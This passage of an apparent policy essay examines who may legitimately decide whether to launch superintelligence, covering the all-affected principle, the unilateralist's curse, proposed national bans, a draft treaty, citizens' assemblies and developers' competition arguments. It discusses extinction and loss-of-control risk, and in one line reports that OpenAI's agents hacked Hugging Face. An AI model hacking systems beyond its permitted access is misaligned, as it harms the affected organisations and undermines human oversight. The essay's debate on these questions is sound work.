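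Even this moderate version calls for a worldwide decision on superintelligence if the risk of extinction is substantial, because a launch would then affect everyone's most basic interest. If the risk were negligible, foreigners could still object to losing their jobs, but governments have always made decisions that put foreigners out of work.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a law binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find difficulties even in its most credible form. It also fits this case badly, because a company that launches a superintelligence passes no law. On a strict reading, the principle would give nobody a say in the launch, even if it killed everyone.

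### Voting on who may vote

Someone still has to draw up the worldwide list, and no vote can settle who should do it. Arrhenius illustrates this in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* with the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on the peace settlement, while people in Great Britain had only their government to represent them. A unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, which an Irish nationalist would have considered a rigged electorate. Both could be sincere democrats. A referendum on who should vote would have raised the same dispute about its own electorate, and so on without end.

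Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering paper on this boundary problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, and Dahl largely agreed. Arrhenius is more optimistic because he separates democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. We need a list of voters before we can use the method, but we can use the ideal to decide who belongs on it. An imperfect body can also set up a better one. An all-male Parliament passed the law that first let British women vote in parliamentary elections, and hardly anyone thinks this made the law illegitimate.

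The boundary is easier to draw for extinction than it was in Ireland, because extinction would affect every living person. But people could still disagree about how much each vote should count. *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* defends weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. In the earlier illustration, where a successful launch adds 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left could end up with 30 or none, and someone with 70 years left could end up with 90 or none. If we measure their stakes by that difference, the younger person should have three times as many votes. If success instead left everyone with 1,400 years, they should have the same number. So we would have to agree on the benefits of superintelligence before we could assign votes, even though those benefits are part of what the vote is about.

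People not yet born can't vote. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, replies that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so their absence doesn't violate the all affected principle. This reply defends the principle, but it also means the principle doesn't protect Maya, whose ancestors lost control of the world before she was born. Anyone who thinks the living are trustees for her has to base that view on something other than this principle.

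### The developers' case

Developers could appeal to the freedom to innovate. In a free society, inventors may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and this has served us well, since officials are bad at predicting which unusual ideas will matter. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two of his co-founders defend this freedom for companies and open-source projects whose models stay below a significant level of capability, but they think the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. That exception is sensible, because an inventor's freedom to risk his own savings or life doesn't entitle him to risk other people's lives.

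The argument from expertise is that developers should decide because they know their systems better than any parliament does, and an ignorant parliament might ban something harmless and permit something deadly. That is a good reason for politicians to listen to developers. But while how likely a system is to escape our control is a technical question, years of training neural networks give nobody special insight into how high a chance of that is acceptable. Aircraft makers also know more about their aircraft than regulators do, and they use that knowledge to convince the regulators.

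A better argument is that a state could use advanced AI to entrench its power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without that support. If a single government owned the only superintelligence, its citizens might never be able to remove it, whereas several private companies would at least keep that power divided. This is a serious reason not to nationalise AI, but a much weaker reason to let companies decide alone what to launch, because a government can regulate AI without building it, as it can with medicines.

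### A green light before guardrails

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, think democracies should ask whether they want artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all before asking how to regulate it. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) use AGI to mean AI that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as the median person. They argue that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern as equals, yet a few people at a few companies are choosing for them to build a technology that could transform their economy, politics and culture. Most of the debate has been about guardrails that would make AGI less harmful. Lazar and Pascal deny that AGI is inevitable, and point to human cloning as a technology that societies decided to hold back.

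Some companies have invited the public to comment on how their AI should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this, but insist that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Whoever asks for comments chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. They also think that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, financial interests will determine its agenda, whatever its legal structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

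Making AGI safe would not fully satisfy some critics. If it governed better than people do, we would be tempted to let it carry out our decisions, then write our rules, and eventually set our priorities. Democracy could end this way even if AGI always followed orders.

Developers accused of acting without democratic permission can reasonably reply that they operate under the laws of elected governments, which could stop them and mostly haven't. A democracy doesn't have to vote on every invention, and a parliament that leaves companies free has arguably made a choice. But inaction is good evidence of permission only if legislators understood what they were permitting, and the people who wrote the laws that let companies sell software were not thinking about extinction. As legislators learn more about the danger, their inaction looks more like a decision, and citizens can hold them responsible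 for it. Even then, a parliament can give permission only on behalf of its own country.

Developers have also praised a higher standard than the law requires. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. If he weren't involved, he said, he would wonder, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* notes that the board never appeared. In 2023 OpenAI still believed that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds within which AI systems operate, but it did not yet know how to arrange this. Amodei wants AI to help democracies resist autocracies. The Truthdig article calls it tyranny to promise democracy after superintelligence arrives while giving people no say in whether to build it.

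Truthdig goes too far in calling Altman's promise a lie, since people often abandon plans they sincerely meant. It also claims that the companies have never sought the public's opinion, but Lazar and Pascal credit some of them with respectable efforts. A company that had never praised democracy would have no better right to decide, so hypocrisy isn't the main problem. Still, Altman's question was fair, and everyone outside his company can now ask him the same thing.

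### One country's voters and everyone else

An elected government has a better claim to decide for everyone than a company does, because it holds office through a fair procedure, has to defend its decisions in public, and can be voted out. But it answers only to its own voters.

When the United States tested the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954, fallout reached inhabited islands in the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Neither the islanders nor the fishermen could vote in American elections. Even if every American had approved of the test, that would not have justified it to the people exposed to the fallout. Likewise, a unanimous American vote to launch superintelligence would not justify the launch to people who had no vote.

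Putting foreigners' lives at risk is different from making them poorer, so it is not enough for a government to reply that nearly everything it does affects foreigners. An interest rate set in Washington can put people out of work in Mexico, and nobody suggests a Mexican vote on it. International law already recognises something like this difference between economic harm and risk to life. In 1941 arbitrators ruled that no state may let fumes from its territory do serious harm in another country, and Canada had to pay for the damage that a smelter in British Columbia had done in the United States. Goodin also falls back on international law where a worldwide electorate isn't achievable. For superintelligence, though, the law would have to prevent the launch instead of awarding damages afterwards.

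Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if things go well. Sharing the benefits would make the risk fairer to her, but it would not give the American government, or any other, the right to take that risk on her behalf.

### Whether a majority may risk a minority's lives

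Even within one country, people who lose a vote on advanced AI could die because of the result. Democracies do sometimes put citizens in mortal danger against their will, for example by conscripting them. But the right to life limits what a vote can authorise. No majority, however large, has the right to kill a few healthy people so that their organs can save others.

A launch would differ from the organ case because the majority would face the same danger as the minority. People who vote to risk their own lives along with everyone else's are not simply using others, but they may still gain more than others do. In a country with many old voters, the old could outvote the young to gain extra years for themselves, partly by risking the lives of people with more years left.

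People who lose a vote usually have two reasons to accept the result: they had an equal say, and they can try to reverse it at the next election. A failed launch would remove the second reason, because there would be no later election that could reverse it. Concern about losing that chance is why many constitutions require more than a simple majority to change basic rights. A majority therefore has more authority to vote for a pause, which a later parliament can end, than for a launch. A pause can also do permanent harm, since a heart patient may die during it, but voters can still end it.

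### Companies, states and humanity

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares how dangerous it would be to live under an AGI project run by a private company, a single government or a group of governments. It assumes that AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI could overpower everyone else. It also assumes that developers have solved alignment by then, so the danger comes from whoever the AI obeys.

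On this comparison, a company is the least likely of the three to end up ruling the world. Its government has an army, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government project has no such power above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A group of governments would have fewer powerful rivals outside it, but its members could restrain one another, so it would not become a dictatorship just because one of them did.

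Forethought nevertheless prefers a government project to a private one, and a joint project of several democracies to either. Company boards were never meant to govern a country, let alone the world. An AI that obeyed the company's chief executive could make that person a dictator, and even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects a government to seize a successful private project in a hurry, without involving its allies.

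The note describes these conclusions as weakly held and not enough to settle which arrangement would be best overall. They also leave room for keeping the developer private. If the government's power over a company is what keeps the company in check, nationalising it removes the separation that this check depends on. A private developer under a watchful democratic government might therefore be safer than a merger of the two, so long as the government can act in time, which perhaps it couldn't in Forethought's very fast scenario.

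Humanity as a whole has the best claim to decide under the all-affected principle, but no existing body could exercise it. Forethought argues against creating one for AGI, because the United States would be unlikely to give up that much power and might go ahead alone if others insisted. Forethought also argues that extending representation from one ruler to a hundred million people matters much more than extending it from there to eight billion. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

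These arguments are about who should control an AGI that works, and they are less convincing about who may permit the risk of building AGI. A coalition representing 800 million people would leave nine-tenths of those in danger without a say, and a person's preference for strong leaders doesn't give anyone else the right to endanger her life.

If humanity is to decide, it also has to decide early. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe a possible "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Once such a system exists, a vote might reflect only what the system's owner wants.

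### The most optimistic developer decides

Leaving the decision to developers has another drawback, which would remain even if all of them were competent and cared only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any member of a group can act alone and affect everyone. For example, in 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. The rabbits went on to ruin huge areas of farmland. It didn't matter how many others would have judged better, because one person was enough to release the rabbits.

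Suppose that launching a certain system would in fact be a disaster. Each developer studies the evidence and has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

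| Chance that each developer is wrong | 1 developer | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the prize is worth. A developer could make a similar allowance by asking, "If I turn out to be the only one who thinks this is safe, am I likely to be right?" Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg calculate how much caution is needed in a simple case, where the true values and the errors have the same spread. If only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead whenever the plan looks better than doing nothing. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only when the plan looks better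 than doing nothing by at least one standard deviation of the error.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when any member of a group can act without the others' agreement, each should hold back from acting alone. The principle also applies to vetoes, because when any one member can block a plan, the group does too little rather than too much.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the principle would have held back many of the people we now admire. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands when most of the profession thought it pointless. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that the principle might not have done more good than harm in the past. But if Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily.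 One reader commenting on the essay advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Developers can follow this advice by disagreeing freely about safety without launching anything based on one company's opinion alone.

The 41% figure depends on simplifications, some of which raise it while others lower it. Developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. If there is a 5% chance that a shared mistake misleads all five, and separate mistakes bring each one's total chance of error to 10%, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to about 28%. But the model leaves out money, ambition and the fear of losing to a rival, all of which make a developer more likely to believe what it hopes is true. It also covers only a single decision. If five developers each faced two such decisions, with independent errors, the chance of at least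 one disaster would be 65%, the same as for ten developers deciding once. The model also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which every developer decides against a system that was safe and would have saved lives.

Handing the decision to governments would not help if each could still act alone, since five states that each have a 10% chance of error produce the same 41% risk. A single decision-maker would lower the risk to 10% but would hold the dangerous monopoly that people fear from the state. If three of the five had to agree and their errors were independent, the chance of at least three being wrong together would be only 0.9%. With the shared mistake it is still about 5%, which is a reason to include people who don't all come from the same few companies.

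A majority vote among five AI companies would therefore prevent many mistakes, but it would not give the companies the right to decide for everyone else. The girl in Azerbaijan would still have no say in whether they put her life at risk.

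## How a collective decision could be made

To give the girl in Azerbaijan a say, somebody would have to settle how her vote counts, who may block a launch, what voters should know beforehand, and who could enforce or reverse the result. Proposals range from an open letter to a world treaty, and few address all of these questions.

### When to lift a ban

In the best-known proposal, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories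 at more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories chose themselves, though, and make up less than a thousandth of 1% of humanity, so they can't make the decision for everyone else.

Someone would have to certify that each condition held, but the Statement doesn't name anyone to do it. A survey could show whether scientists agree, but the result would depend on which scientists it included. AI companies employ many of the people who know the systems best, and those people often have a financial stake in the answer. One model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review the published research and whose member governments approve the summary line by line. Governments would find it hard to ignore a similar panel on AI, but a government that wanted to launch could hold out for softer wording.

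Even near-unanimity among experts might not be enough. If five experts out of 100 put the risk of a launch at 10% and we give each expert equal weight, the combined estimate is at least 0.5%, however small the other 95 think the risk is. The first condition therefore needs a risk threshold as well as a minimum number of experts who agree.

Certifying that the condition does not hold is much easier. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

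"Strong public buy-in" is just as vague. It could mean approval by a large majority of the world's population or by a majority in every country, and a launch could meet the first standard without meeting the second. China and India have about 35% of the world's people. If 90% of them approved of a launch and 45% approved in every other country, the launch would have 61% support worldwide but majority support in only two countries. The timing also matters, because people who approved before the scientists had reported would not know what they were approving.

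A House of Commons committee has suggested how Britain could divide responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause training and prohibit deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that companies now apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee's plan would end this practice only in Britain.

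### National bans

The Labour MP Alex Sobel wants Britain to go further and prohibit superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls it the world's first bill to do this. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill. The text before Parliament may differ from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but the draft shows how a national ban could work.

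The draft would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Building a system to find out whether it meets this definition would be unsafe, so the draft also covers the steps leading up to it. Developers could not let AI systems carry out AI research largely on their own. They would also have to take precautions against improving a system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. Neither good intentions nor following an industry code would be a defence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and the ban would bind the government too.

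The Home Secretary would write the detailed rules, most of which would take effect unless Parliament voted them down. Before setting precautions, the minister would have to give Parliament the evidence behind them, and then review that evidence at least every six months. This would keep the decision better informed than most proposals would. But the draft contains no test for ending the ban. Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary majority, with or without a scientific consensus.

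The ban also couldn't stop a launch in California, because it applies only when a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. The draft therefore obliges the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold a ministerial meeting about it at least twice a year.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely pass and often serve to pressure the government (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,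 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would take advice from a board of experts and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

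*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition includes far more than AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost everything, and a court might decide that some existing systems already qualify. If so, the agency would destroy products that millions of people use, without a scientific finding that those products threatened anyone's life.

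Sanders says in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". His bill would leave the decision to Congress and the president, who could veto the bill. People in other countries would have no vote, but they would have less reason to demand one because a ban would expose them to much less danger than launching superintelligence would. They would have a stronger complaint if a later Congress repealed the ban.

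### Promises by the companies

President Trump has taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor might catch a dangerous system that the company's own staff had missed. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore findings it disliked, and the public has no part in it except through a president who opposes stricter rules. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

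The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also called for "pacing" AI development. Amodei's version relies more on law than the accord does. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent evaluators and measures to manage the speed of development. Miotti objects that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction, which is too strong because safety research could use the extra time. But a slower pace determines only the timing of a launch, and someone would still have to decide whether to launch at all.

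Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or delay if their systems became too capable for their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest otherwise, though the company alone decides when to end them.

### A treaty led by two powers

Burnham hopes to reach a wider agreement in November 2027, when Britain hosts a summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for his "Manchester Compact": humans stay in control of AI, developers are open about the risks, independent experts check them, and the public benefits. The published principles do not include a ban on superintelligence. Burnham says elected governments must shape AI's future, but not every G20 government is elected.

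In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable.

The treaty's main limit is on the computing used to train models. Developers train a model by having chips do an enormous number of calculations, and the treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1 in the same way, since that Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about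 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors could enforce the limit by tracking chips, because the most capable models need thousands of specialised ones from a few suppliers. States would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. But they would pass 10<sup>22</sup> in about two weeks, so a small hidden cluster could still carry out runs that need approval.

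As algorithms improve, developers will get a more capable model out of the same 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Enforcing this ban would be more intrusive than counting chips, and less reliable because a researcher can carry an algorithm in their head.

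An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could admit other members. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. But this could also let two governments, which represent about a fifth of humanity, relax the limits for everyone. Most of the people put in danger would have no representative on the council.

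Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects where power lies, since no ban can work without the United States and China. That is a good argument for letting each of them block a treaty, but not for letting them lift the ban by themselves. Lifting the ban should need wider agreement than imposing it, because a later council could end a pause but could not undo a catastrophe.

The treaty could also require, for example, the approval of two-thirds of the states in the United Nations General Assembly. On its own this would be a strange test, because the smallest two-thirds of member states contain only about 8% of the world's people. The European Union faces a similar problem, and most of its laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A similar rule would prevent both a few large countries and many tiny ones from deciding for the rest. It would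 still count the votes of governments rather than people, and many governments don't represent their citizens.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is worse in that respect. They also admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

### What international law may already require

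Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI. If they are right, a treaty would put an existing duty into practice. No treaty does this yet. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it doesn't specifically address existential risk.

A legal duty would help countries without a seat on any council. The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for its opinion on what the law requires. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with about 300,000 people, led a campaign for such an opinion on climate change, and in July 2025 the court found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A small country could lead a similar campaign on AI.

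The court's opinion would not be binding, and it might not be clear either. In 1996 the judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held for a state defending itself when its survival was at stake. They split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. A government that felt threatened by a rival's superintelligence could claim the same exception.

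### Referendums

Treaties and courts leave the decision to officials, but voters have sometimes decided about a dangerous technology themselves. By 1978 Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The government held a referendum on whether to switch it on, and 50.5% voted against. The station never opened, even though the margin was under 30,000 votes and a great deal of money had already been spent on it.

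The vote also showed how a referendum can go wrong. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. In a world referendum on superintelligence, many people might likewise vote based on what they think of Altman, America or China.

In 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. An expiry date is a simple way to make sure somebody reconsiders a ban. But Parliament has extended this one several times without asking the voters again, so a temporary ban can last for decades after a single referendum.

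No institution could run a referendum for the whole world. Countries could vote on the same day, but some governments would rig the count, and a few would refuse to hold a vote. A referendum by itself would also not give voters the knowledge Häggström thinks they need.

### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies are better at informing the people who decide. Organisers choose members by lot, let them question experts with different views, and ask them for recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing it for any reason. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly and the referendum didn't vote on identical questions, but the assembly had shown politicians that ordinary people could discuss a bitter issue calmly and favour a change.

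Voters don't always approve proposals that come from an assembly. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments on the family and care that came from a later citizens' assembly, though the government had changed the assembly's wording. Politicians may not follow an assembly's proposals either. Emmanuel Macron told 150 French citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. An assembly on superintelligence would need a legal guarantee that its verdict would lead to a vote or a binding decision.

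In 2021 organisers tried a worldwide version, the Global Assembly, before the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. They picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups then recruited people there to discuss the climate online, with interpreters. People in both democracies and dictatorships could take part, but governments did not have to act on what the assembly said.

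The assembly had only 100 members, so each represented about 80 million people. The table shows how often a majority of a randomly chosen assembly would support a launch that most of the world opposed, if nobody changed their mind during the discussion.

| Share of the world opposed | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 31% | 10% |
| 55% | 13% | Less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 2% | Almost never |

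An assembly of 1,000 would therefore reflect world opinion well unless opinion was closely divided, in which case a launch would hardly have strong public support anyway. The larger danger is that the members would not be a random sample, because people who are busy, ill or suspicious of the organisers tend to decline. Whoever chooses the experts can also influence the result, and nearly everyone who understands the most advanced systems has worked for a developer.

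### Speaking for future people

A lottery can't select people who haven't been born, so someone alive has to represent them. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations, whose head could delay a bill by asking for time to examine it. Parliament did not appoint a successor after the first head's five-year term. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. She opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, partly because of its cost. She had no power to stop it herself. Politicians can easily ignore a representative who has no power, but one with real power annoys them, and they can abolish the post.

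In 2015, organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan the town's future as if they were living there in 2060. These residents gave more priority to problems that would take decades to solve than residents who spoke for themselves did. Members of an assembly on AI could do the same, but they would have to guess what their descendants would want. One member might imagine a descendant living under a superintelligence she can't switch off, while another might imagine one dying of a disease that superintelligence would have cured.

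A representative of future people could be allowed to delay a launch for a few years, but not to forbid it forever. The delay would give living people time to find a mistake without letting an unelected official overrule them permanently.

### Cloning and mirror life

After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. They never agreed on a binding world treaty, because some also wanted it to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a baby. Countries can evidently hold back a technology without agreeing on every detail or setting up a world authority.

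But few people wanted a cloned child, and there was little money in making one. A single violation also wouldn't have ended the ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies, which most scientists considered unacceptable. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the restraint largely held. A single violation of a ban on superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, so the ban would have to be far stricter than the rules on cloning.

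A related example for supporters of an early ban is the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker recalled that Mary Warnock's committee proposed the limit long before the science made it necessary, and compared this with superintelligence today. It is easier to agree on a limit before anyone stands to gain from crossing it. When researchers came close to 14 days in 2016, some soon asked for more time, and an international society of stem-cell scientists relaxed its guidelines in 2021. A limit on AI would probably come under similar pressure once developers came close to it.

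Mirror life is a closer comparison because it might threaten people everywhere. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread out of control. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

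AI developers could follow this example by putting the burden of proof on themselves. The scientists decided without a public vote, though, and their appeal has no legal force. They also gave up much less than AI companies would. Nobody had invested billions in mirror bacteria, and chemists can still make mirror-image drugs without creating a living cell. People hope superintelligence will find cures for diseases, and it is much less clear how many of those cures a more limited AI could find.

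## Whether competition excuses those who build

The scientists who gave up on mirror cells had little reason to fear that a rival would make one the following year. AI developers do fear their rivals, and many of them think this changes what they are morally permitted to do. Their argument has three premises. The first is that somebody will build superintelligence whether or not this company takes part. The second is that having a careful company among the leaders lowers the total risk. The third is that a company is morally permitted, and perhaps even obliged, to do what lowers the total risk. Developers need this argument only if they think the risk is more than negligible. If all three premises are true, a company is permitted to build a system even if it thinks the system has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

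### The argument in the developers' words

In its 2023 text on governing superintelligence, OpenAI gave two reasons for building it. It said superintelligence would make the world much better, and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the cost of building it falls every year and more and more groups are trying. Stopping them all, OpenAI argued, would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail.

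In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote of his own industry, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He expected authoritarian countries to continue even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade those countries to stop too.

The second premise is the reason Anthropic exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he hoped a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would have been without that company. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

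### Whether someone else would build it

"Someone will build it anyway" can mean that someone will build it eventually, or that someone will build it just as soon and at least as dangerously. To justify building it, a developer needs the second claim to be true. If one company's withdrawal delayed superintelligence by two years, safety researchers could use that time.

A small company's withdrawal might delay nothing. But two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the most advanced work, as the newsletter writer Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If one of them stopped, the other would have less reason to hurry.

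People who defend building advanced AI usually point to competition from China. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who thinks that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cites a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba. But one company's plan is not a national programme, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on.

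Predictions about what is inevitable can also change quickly. In January 2026 Amodei thought that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace". He still rejected a complete halt, and he had new reasons to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. But Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him, which few people would have predicted in January.

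Each company is partly forecasting the behavior of other companies that are making the same forecast. If five companies each build only because the other four will, the outcome depends on five decisions that the companies could make together. OpenAI itself suggested in 2023 that developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grow each year. Felstead (2026) warns that American antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to pause, but legislators could remove that obstacle.

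### Whether a careful company makes the race safer

Even if someone else would eventually build superintelligence, an extra competitor may bring the date forward. Suppose a typical developer's superintelligence would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if launched today, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the existing companies launched in ten years, the risk would be 30% × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 10.5%.

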